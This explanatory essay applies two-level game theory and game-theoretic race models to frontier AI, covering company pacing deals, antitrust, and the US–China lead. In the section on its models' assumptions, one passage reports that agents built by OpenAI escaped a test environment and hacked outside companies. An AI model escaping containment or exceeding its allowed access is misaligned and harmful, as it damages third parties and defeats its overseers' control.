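# Two-level games in frontier AI: company restraint at home and competition between states

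## What is a two-level game, and who are its players in frontier AI?

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a leader has to satisfy foreign counterparts and constituents at home at once. The political scientist Robert Putnam set out the idea in 1988, and scholars have since applied it to trade talks, arms control, human rights and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

The idea also fits, with some stretching, a problem in frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The leading companies are in the United States and China. A company that worries about the dangers of its own products can practice restraint by developing or releasing AI more slowly, or under stricter conditions, than it could. If it does so alone, it mostly loses business. So the companies of one country might make a domestic deal, an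 agreement to hold back together, with or without their government. The deal would not bind rivals in the other country. If those rivals press on, the companies inside the deal lose ground, and their own government may urge them to speed up for the sake of national advantage.

### Bonn, 1978

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) starts with a summit of Western and Japanese leaders in Bonn. The rich economies were recovering poorly from the first oil shock, and the Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more to help the others recover. The Germans and the Japanese answered that countries that had managed their economies carefully should not have to rescue those that had overspent. The Germans also complained about how much oil Americans imported.

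At Bonn the leaders struck a bargain. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of West Germany's national product. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift the controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of the bargain, though Carter's advisers had the painful part of decontrol postponed until after the 1980 election.

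Putnam's explanation is that each of these governments was divided. Officials in Schmidt's office already wanted a stimulus but could not get it past the Finance Ministry and the central bank. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end but privately welcomed the pressure. In Tokyo, the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil. In each country, a minority wanted what the foreigners were demanding, and the demand gave that minority enough influence to win. Putnam grants that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit, but neither foreign pressure nor domestic politics alone would explain these events.

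### Ratification and the win-set

Putnam pictures a leader playing at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, which he calls Level I. Legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic table, Level II. Every move counts at both tables, so a move that makes sense at one can be ruinous at the other.

Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and constituents at Level II then accept or reject it. Putnam calls this second step ratification, and he uses the word for any domestic consent, formal or informal, that is needed to carry out the agreement. Examples include a two-thirds vote of the US Senate on a treaty and the cooperation of labor unions with an austerity program that their government has arranged with the IMF. If constituents amend the agreement, the other side has to approve the change or the bargaining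 starts again.

A country's win-set is the set of international agreements its constituents would ratify. A deal is possible only where countries' win-sets overlap.

Take an invented example. The United States and China negotiate a yearly cap on the growth of training compute, the amount of computation that a developer uses to train a model. American constituents would accept any cap between 2x and 4x, so that next year's largest training run could use at most two to four times the computation of this year's. Chinese constituents would accept anything from 3x to 5x. Every cap from 3x to 4x would pass in both countries, and the negotiators can haggle within that range. (There is more to haggle over than it seems. Over three years, 3x a year allows a 27-fold increase and 4x a 64-fold one.)

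Suppose a Chinese model then turns out far better than American officials expected, or hackers use one against an American utility. Congress decides that American companies need looser limits and refuses any cap below 6x. The Americans will now accept only 6x or more and the Chinese only 5x or less, so no cap satisfies both, even though the president may want a deal as much as a week earlier.

The incident is worse if it comes after the signing. Suppose the two leaders have agreed on a cap of 3.5x, but Congress blocks the law that would enforce it and American companies exceed the cap. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which a party breaks an agreement because it cannot get consent at home. In voluntary defection, a leader could keep the promise but chooses not to. The two can be hard to tell apart from abroad, and a leader who has cheated has an incentive to blame the legislature.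 Putnam's examples of involuntary defection include an American promise in the Kennedy Round trade talks to abolish a customs rule, which Congress declined to ratify, and a promise on textiles that the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, made to President Nixon but could not deliver.

At Bonn the leaders worried much less about cheating than about whether Carter could keep his promise on oil. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn beforehand, and later explained his political troubles to Schmidt in person, to persuade the chancellor that he couldn't lift oil price controls immediately but could by 1981. Anyone designing an AI agreement has to distinguish cheating from an inability to deliver, because the two need different remedies. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, can expose cheating but can't help a leader get a bill through Congress.

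### The uses of a small win-set

A narrow win-set can help a leader in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator gains strength from being visibly unable to concede, and Putnam builds this into the theory. In the cap example, suppose the Americans want the tightest possible cap and the Chinese want the loosest. If the Senate makes it known that it will reject anything above 3.5x, the range of possible deals shrinks from 3x–4x to 3x–3.5x, in the Americans' favor. If the Senate sets its limit at 2.5x, no deal is possible. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state used this tactic several times, warning the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

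Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that states avoid tying their hands when they make military threats, because they want to be able to back out of a war they would rather not fight. His argument is about threats, so it doesn't contradict Schelling's point about concessions. But an AI negotiation would involve both threats and concessions. A president who swore to race ahead unless China accepted a cap would be making a threat, and might later want a way out of it.

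### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three determinants: the preferences and coalitions of constituents, the institutions through which they ratify, and the strategies of the negotiators.

On preferences, he mainly argues that constituents compare a proposed deal with no deal, so the people who would lose little without one are the hardest to please. He therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. In AI, support for a deal depends largely on what people expect to happen without one. A senator who expects American companies to stay ahead, and thinks that being ahead is safe, gives up a lot by accepting a cap, while one who expects the race to end in an uncontrollable system would accept almost any cap.

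Division at home can help a negotiator by making more deals acceptable. Suppose legislators compare two possible agreements, A and B, with no agreement. Forty-five percent would accept A but prefer no agreement to B, another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no agreement to A, and the last 10 percent would accept either. A and B each get 55 percent against no agreement, so both are in the win-set. If 90 percent would accept only A, B would get 10 percent and fail. If A is a cap on compute and B is a rule that outsiders test every model before release, a divided Congress leaves the negotiator with two deals to offer instead of one. Putnam's argument applies when constituents want different things. When they all want the same thing and disagree only about how hard to push for it, as in most arms talks, division just strengthens the hawks.

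Institutions affect the win-set more mechanically. A two-thirds rule makes it smaller than a simple majority would, and strong party discipline makes it larger. Leaders who are more independent of their constituents also have larger win-sets, but they are less able to refuse a deal by citing domestic opposition. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship, for example, cannot easily claim that the public would reject its terms.

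Negotiators can win votes at home by offering favors, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to help win over wavering senators on the Panama treaty. They can also link issues, so that a deal abroad gives constituents something that domestic politics could never have supplied. The obvious example here would be American chip exports in exchange for a Chinese cap. Pressure from abroad can also move opinion at home by itself, an effect that Putnam calls reverberation. At Bonn it moved opinion toward the deal. But Putnam warns that pressure from a country the public regards as an adversary is more likely to cause a backlash, which applies far more to the United States and China than to the allies at Bonn. Praise from a Chinese official would therefore probably do little to help an American who advocates slowing down.

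### The players

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among around five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and one between the two superpowers. Companies are players in both, and they decide how fast to train models and when to release them. Economists can model the contest among companies without including a rival state, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does.

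Frontier AI companies are also constituents who lobby. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects submissions in which OpenAI argues that state-level AI rules could hurt American competitiveness and national security, and Google asks for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. But by May 2026 the leading companies were becoming more open to state safety laws, as long as the states copied one another, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

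The chief negotiators would be the American president and the Chinese leader, or whomever they send. During the 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the two countries would start talking about AI, as ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts. A chief negotiator can also block a deal that his country would accept. Putnam estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have lived with, and argues that President Wilson himself blocked it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, cites the four-year presidential cycle as a reason why a ruling party's short-term choices may contradict the country's long-term interest.

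The domestic players behind the negotiators include government agencies, some of them responsible for security. Putnam thought that "the state" should take a plural verb, and the American list supports his point. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine bodies that could contribute, including the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the State Department. It finds that none of them is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy with China on AI risk. The Chinese list is about as long and ranges from the internet regulator to the army.

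Legislatures ratify agreements, and they can also complicate negotiations before there is anything to ratify. Axios quotes Senator Jim Banks on the "dual mandate" of winning the race against China while managing security risks, and reports that Senator Chris Coons opposes letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips. In China, an analysis from Fudan University cites a House committee's bill and a White House memorandum on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as evidence that American domestic pressure for tighter chip controls had not eased around the summit. Putnam would caution against too much confidence in such readings, since in 1978 most American officials failed to notice the game that Schmidt was playing in his own cabinet.

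Voters and the people who pay to reach them are also players. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans said that AI needs regulation, and says that 60 percent of Trump voters worry about its rapid development. He also describes Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised more than $125 million by June 2026, and it argues that AI rules would let China take the lead. This puts its donors at odds with most of the public in the poll. In Putnam's account the donors have an advantage, since people with concentrated interests take part in ratification fights and people with diffuse worries often do not. An incident that frightened the public could change who takes part.

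### Why a few months might matter

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, measured in months of progress at the frontier. If a lead of a few months were worth only a few months' profits, the players would have less to fight over. It might be worth far more because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors, so that progress leads to faster progress. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when its systems begin to do research four times as fast as its staff did. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has done a year's work at the old pace, so the gap in capability has grown from three months of ordinary progress to twelve. If each new system speeds up work on the next, the gap keeps widening.

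*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models an extreme version, in which the race stops when one country builds superintelligence and the winner's safety level determines the chance that humans lose control. It suggests that later work drop the assumption that the race stops there, since a race could continue after the first country succeeds. Physical constraints also slow the race. Ferguson's list includes chip factories, lithography machines, electricity and capital, none of which faster research can supply overnight.

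The size of the effect is uncertain, but belief in it is enough to affect the two-level game. Constituents who think a short lead settles everything will see a cap as an enormous gamble. Others will want the cap more, because they think a system that improves itself in weeks leaves no time for testing. Nobody can measure the lead very well either, because outsiders see a company's best internal systems only after a delay, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a deployment lag in its model.

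### Where the theory fits badly

Putnam worked mainly from a summit where allies bargained over budgets and oil. In his model, leaders reach an agreement abroad and then seek consent at home. An AI slowdown may run the other way, with the companies of one country agreeing first. No foreign government votes on a domestic deal, and there may be no talks abroad at all, only a rival state deciding whether to keep building. The win-set is still useful, but the question becomes how much restraint the companies and their government will keep accepting, given what the rival is doing. Putnam left some room for this, since he split the process into two stages to make it easier to explain and said that bargaining at home usually starts before the talks abroad.

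Ownership is a bigger difference. Carter could free oil prices by administrative decision, but a president has no similarly ready way to control a private company's training runs. The companies therefore belong among the ratifiers, much like the unions in the IMF example, since an agreement fails if they will not carry it out. Foreigners may instead see the companies as part of the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) quotes research showing that Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. On that reading, Chinese leaders would treat a company's recklessness as the government's and blame the president for a defection that the president could not have prevented.

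Putnam's model has only one formal link between the levels, the chief negotiator, but AI companies from rival states have signed pledges together. Putnam noticed that a mining corporation might advise both governments in the same negotiation, and he left such alliances for later work. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a similar situation, in which governments use AI rules to compete with one another while companies behave strategically and sometimes try to capture the rule-makers.

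Finally, the theory fits imperfectly because one side, China, is a one-party state. Putnam argues that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty, and ministries, generals or companies in China could presumably obstruct an agreement that the Party leadership had made. But the theory does predict an asymmetry, since Chinese negotiators have good reason to fear that an American president will be unable to carry out an agreement, while Americans will mostly fear that a Chinese leader who could carry one out will choose not to. If China did not comply, Americans would have few ways to tell from outside whether its leader had been unable or unwilling.

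*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) addressed some of these limits. Its eleven studies extended the theory from friendly economic summits to negotiations over nuclear missiles in Europe, East-West bargaining over Germany, the Camp David talks and a semiconductor dispute between the United States and Japan. These cases are closer to AI than the Bonn summit is, because the parties were often adversaries and security was at stake.

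Helen Milner's 1997 book *Interests, Institutions, and Information* models an executive, a legislature and interest groups that share power, instead of one negotiator facing many constituents. Milner is more pessimistic than Putnam about domestic division, and thinks cooperation becomes less likely the further apart the executive and the legislature are. She also describes how interest groups inform legislators, a role Putnam had not spelled out. Legislators know less than the executive about what an agreement will do, so they rely on the positions of groups that do know. Few members of Congress could judge a 3.5x cap on training compute for themselves, so they would look at which AI companies supported it, and those companies would have their own reasons for what they told Congress.

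## When can rival companies slow down without being forced to?

A legislator who looks to AI companies for guidance on a cap needs to know what those companies would do if nobody forced them. That is easier to work out if we first assume that every frontier developer is in one country.

### The dilemma the companies describe

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier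 verifiably did the same. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), attributing the reluctance of any company or country to slow down alone to "intense competitive pressure".

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. So does Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which adds that the stock market also discourages restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies earn 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Racing earns more against a rival that slows down (4 instead of 3) and against a rival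 that races (2 instead of 1). So both race and earn 2 each instead of 3.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the label, and the executives' own words count against it too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause. Hassabis and Amodei said the opposite. Their words fit a different game, in which racing alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, because the lone racer still risks a disaster. Slowing down is then the best reply to a rival that slows down, and racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two companies in it need confidence in each other more than they need a policeman. (Of course, an executive who planned to race alone might say the same things in public.)

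Appeals alone haven't produced that confidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but as Felstead notes, no lab paused.

### A model with a moving safety threshold

Whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how dangerous and how profitable racing is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work this out for two profit-maximizing companies.

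At every moment, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing at full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. The frontier is the leading company's capability.

A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, also rises, at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises as much in a year as the frontier advances in six months of racing. Pacing means advancing the frontier at exactly *g*, so that it stays at the threshold.

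No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that may be constant or may grow as the frontier pulls further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever of them caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

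Until a disaster happens, each unit of capability a company gains raises its own profit by α and lowers its rival's by β, and development costs nothing. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow by α − β for each unit of capability they both gain.

### A worked case

In this example, the discount rate is 0.15, so next year's profit counts for about 15 percent less than this year's. Net profit growth (α − β) is 0.10, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. The two companies start level, right on the threshold.

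If both companies race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. They discount future profits by 15 percent a year, so the net discount rate is 5 percent. The hazard adds to that rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.05 + hazard) times current yearly profit to each company. If both pace, they advance at half speed and their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current yearly profit.

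With a hazard of 2 percent a year, racing is worth 14.3, so both companies prefer it. With a hazard of 10 percent, racing is worth only 6.7, so they prefer to slow down. Racing and slowing down are worth the same at 5 percent, a hazard that adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The companies tolerate this much risk because, in the model, they stand to lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

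These figures compare two futures in which both companies behave alike. Either future may be unstable, because each company controls only its own speed and might gain by changing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, patterns of behavior in which neither company could do better by changing only its own conduct, whatever position the two have reached.

Pacing can't last when the hazard is below 5 percent. A company that races faces no more risk than it would in a joint race, and its rival is never further along than it would be in one. The company therefore gets at least the joint racing payoff, which is higher than the payoff from pacing. Above 5 percent, pacing can be an equilibrium because if one company pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader gains too little from its head start to make breaking away worthwhile.

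But racing can also remain an equilibrium above 5 percent, because a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, where a company in the lead would rather wait at the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down.

The first cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), depends on net growth, α − β, while the second depends on α alone. How much of a company's growth comes at its rival's expense therefore matters. In the table, α is 0.16 and β is 0.06 under mild rivalry, and α is 0.50 and β is 0.40 under fierce rivalry, so net growth is 0.10 in both cases.

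| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium under mild rivalry | Equilibrium under fierce rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only | Racing only |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Pacing only | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 2.9 | 10 | Pacing only | Pacing only |

Under fierce rivalry, racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 25 percent. At a hazard of 20 percent, each company gets 4 if both race and 10 if both pace, but each will still race if it expects the other to. The same assurance game arises across a wide range of hazards.

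Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing is worth 14.3 and the first cutoff falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. A higher hazard also favors pacing. Patience does too, but only if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because patient companies give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race.

Companies can also try to slow down too late. Suppose the frontier is already above the threshold, so that both companies would have to pause until safety caught up. The model's formulas imply that they would wait at most about eleven months with a 6 percent hazard, and a little over three years with a 10 percent hazard. If safety needed longer, both would prefer to race.

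### Capabilities that rivals can't see

So far we have assumed that each company sees its rival's speed instantly, which real companies cannot do. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Competitors could not have learned this from any product on sale.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. With a one-year lag and *g* at 0.5, it gets half a unit ahead, or six months of racing. The rival then races too, but both are now at full speed, so the gap never closes.

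Below the first cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the second it can survive any lag. Between them, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With a 6 percent hazard, the paper's condition gives a maximum of nearly four years under mild rivalry and about six months under fierce rivalry. Companies that compete fiercely for the same customers could therefore lose a deal they both want because of a few months of secrecy.

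Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for other companies to do the same.

Detecting a rival's stop more quickly does not always help companies slow down. *Racing to Ruin* models companies that can never restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. Both race until disaster if trust is low, but two rational companies rarely race forever if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped prefers to wait and stop second.

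Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, were more pessimistic about information. In their model, several teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Suppose there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If every team knows every team's capability, the chance is 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

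The two results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. They use what they learn about a rival's strength to decide how much safety to give up, and they can't respond to what the rival does. Companies that keep adjusting their speed can respond to a rival's conduct, so seeing that conduct helps them cooperate. An evaluator might therefore do more good by reporting whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace than by publishing exactly how strong its unreleased models are.

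### Where the assumptions strain

There are more than two frontier companies. In a footnote to *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh extend part of their reasoning to any number of companies, provided that each sees immediately when another stops. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, is less encouraging. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the same resources are spread across more companies. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, because a company that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. In the same model, though, if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, as UChicago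 News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

The assumption that a disaster ruins everyone fits an uncontrollable system better than an ordinary accident. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and OpenAI paused its own training. Amodei later urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, which he would hardly have needed to do if all of them had been harmed.

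When a risk falls only on the person taking it, people may respond more to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more money, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had a similar effect. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the participants weren't running companies. Still, people who copy their rivals could sustain a slowdown as easily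 as end one.

The model also assumes that both companies know *g*, the speed at which safety is advancing. In practice nobody knows this, and disagreement about it could be enough to prevent a deal. If the hazard is 4 percent, for example, a company that believes *g* is 0.8 would prefer pacing, while one that believes it is 0.5 would prefer racing. Safety work may also depend on capabilities. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, whereas current models can teach them a lot. If he is right, stopping too early would slow safety work as well.

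Finally, the model has no government, while American companies are subject to antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily hold that agreements among competitors to limit output are illegal, without considering their justification. Felstead thinks a company that decides by itself to pause runs little legal risk, but companies that formally agree to pause run a great deal. The commitments and checks that would make an agreement work would also help prove in court that it existed.

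In the model, pacing needs no contract because each company keeps to it out of self-interest. But where racing and pacing are both equilibria, each company has to expect the others to pace, and the obvious way to create that expectation is to talk about pacing in public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his essay, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Within a week, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that these statements were part of an illegal deal (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say they do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

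Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for one. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still featured a debate over whether such cooperation needs an exemption.

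## How does a rival abroad change what companies at home can agree?

Suppose Congress grants the exemption and the American companies agree to pace their development, but a Chinese developer outside the deal keeps going. The danger from its models remains, so the deal improves safety less than it would if every frontier developer were American. The deal also lasts only while American models stay ahead, because many of the people who must consent to it, including some of the companies' own chiefs, will accept it only on that condition.

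### How long a lead lasts

The time limit on the deal is how long the home companies' lead over the rival lasts. Their lead is L months, their speed under the deal is s, and the rival's speed is r, where 1 is the speed at which the home companies would race. If r is greater than s, the lead shrinks by r − s months each month and runs out after L/(r − s) months. Otherwise, it never runs out.

If the home companies lead by 6 months and run at half speed (s = 0.5) while the rival runs at full speed (r = 1), the lead lasts 6/(1 − 0.5), or 12 months. In that year the home companies make six months of progress, so safety researchers gain six months compared with a race. They would gain the same from a complete pause of six months, or from 30 months at a speed of 0.8. Against a rival at full speed, the home companies can't gain more time than their lead, however they spread it out. Amodei's position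 that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects follows this logic. Bauschard (2026) quotes and disputes that position in *The Race to What?*

If the rival partly imitates the home companies, it slows down when they do. Suppose 60 percent of its progress comes from following their models and 40 percent from its own work. When the home companies drop to half speed, the rival drops to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7 of full speed. A six-month lead then lasts 6/(0.7 − 0.5), or 30 months, and safety researchers gain 15 months instead of six. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive argues along these lines that the United States might slow AI worldwide by pacing its own models, without a treaty, but calls the idea speculation.

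If American companies slowed down, a rival six months behind would slow down only after a delay, because it would still have six months of American models to learn from. But an imitator can hardly overtake the companies it imitates, so its last few months of catching up should be the hardest.

### How big is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Every frontier model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

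In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every American model except the two newest on one widely used ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). The same month, the British and American governments' AI testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in their tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

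*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report from The Information that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions in October. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an earlier American model within 93 days. The Moonshot model still trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on another index.

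These estimates differ partly because the analysts measure different things. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. An analyst can measure the time gap from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, from the one that scores just below it, or between smooth curves drawn through both countries' scores. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the curves. Bauschard asks which kind of lead is being measured. One country could have the model that is best at mathematics while the other uses the most AI in its factories, and he thinks a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other.

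For a domestic deal, the disagreement is enormous. This is how long different leads would last with the home companies at half speed:

| Lead now | Rival at full speed (r = 1) | Imitating rival (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 45 months |

Someone who agrees with Fedasiuk would give the deal a couple of months. Someone who trusts the hacking tests might give it years.

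### What sets the rival's speed?

If the gap between Chinese and American developers has stayed around seven months since 2023, the two have advanced at about the same pace, and China's chips alone don't explain how its developers kept up.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true number could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the Chinese site by early 2028. The national gap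 is similar. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese developers partly got around this by using American chips in other countries. Parekh reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that this access was vital to training Kimi K3. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries to have licenses if they host such chips for Chinese users. If the rule works, r should fall. It may later rise again if the curbs lead China to develop its own chips faster, as experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think they will, even though the curbs hurt Chinese developers now.

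Distillation matters more for the formula, because it links the rival's rate of progress to that of companies at home. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

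China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson disputed whether anyone had done anything wrong more than the agencies' account of the facts.

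*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and government documents, which found that distillation has spread in China from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

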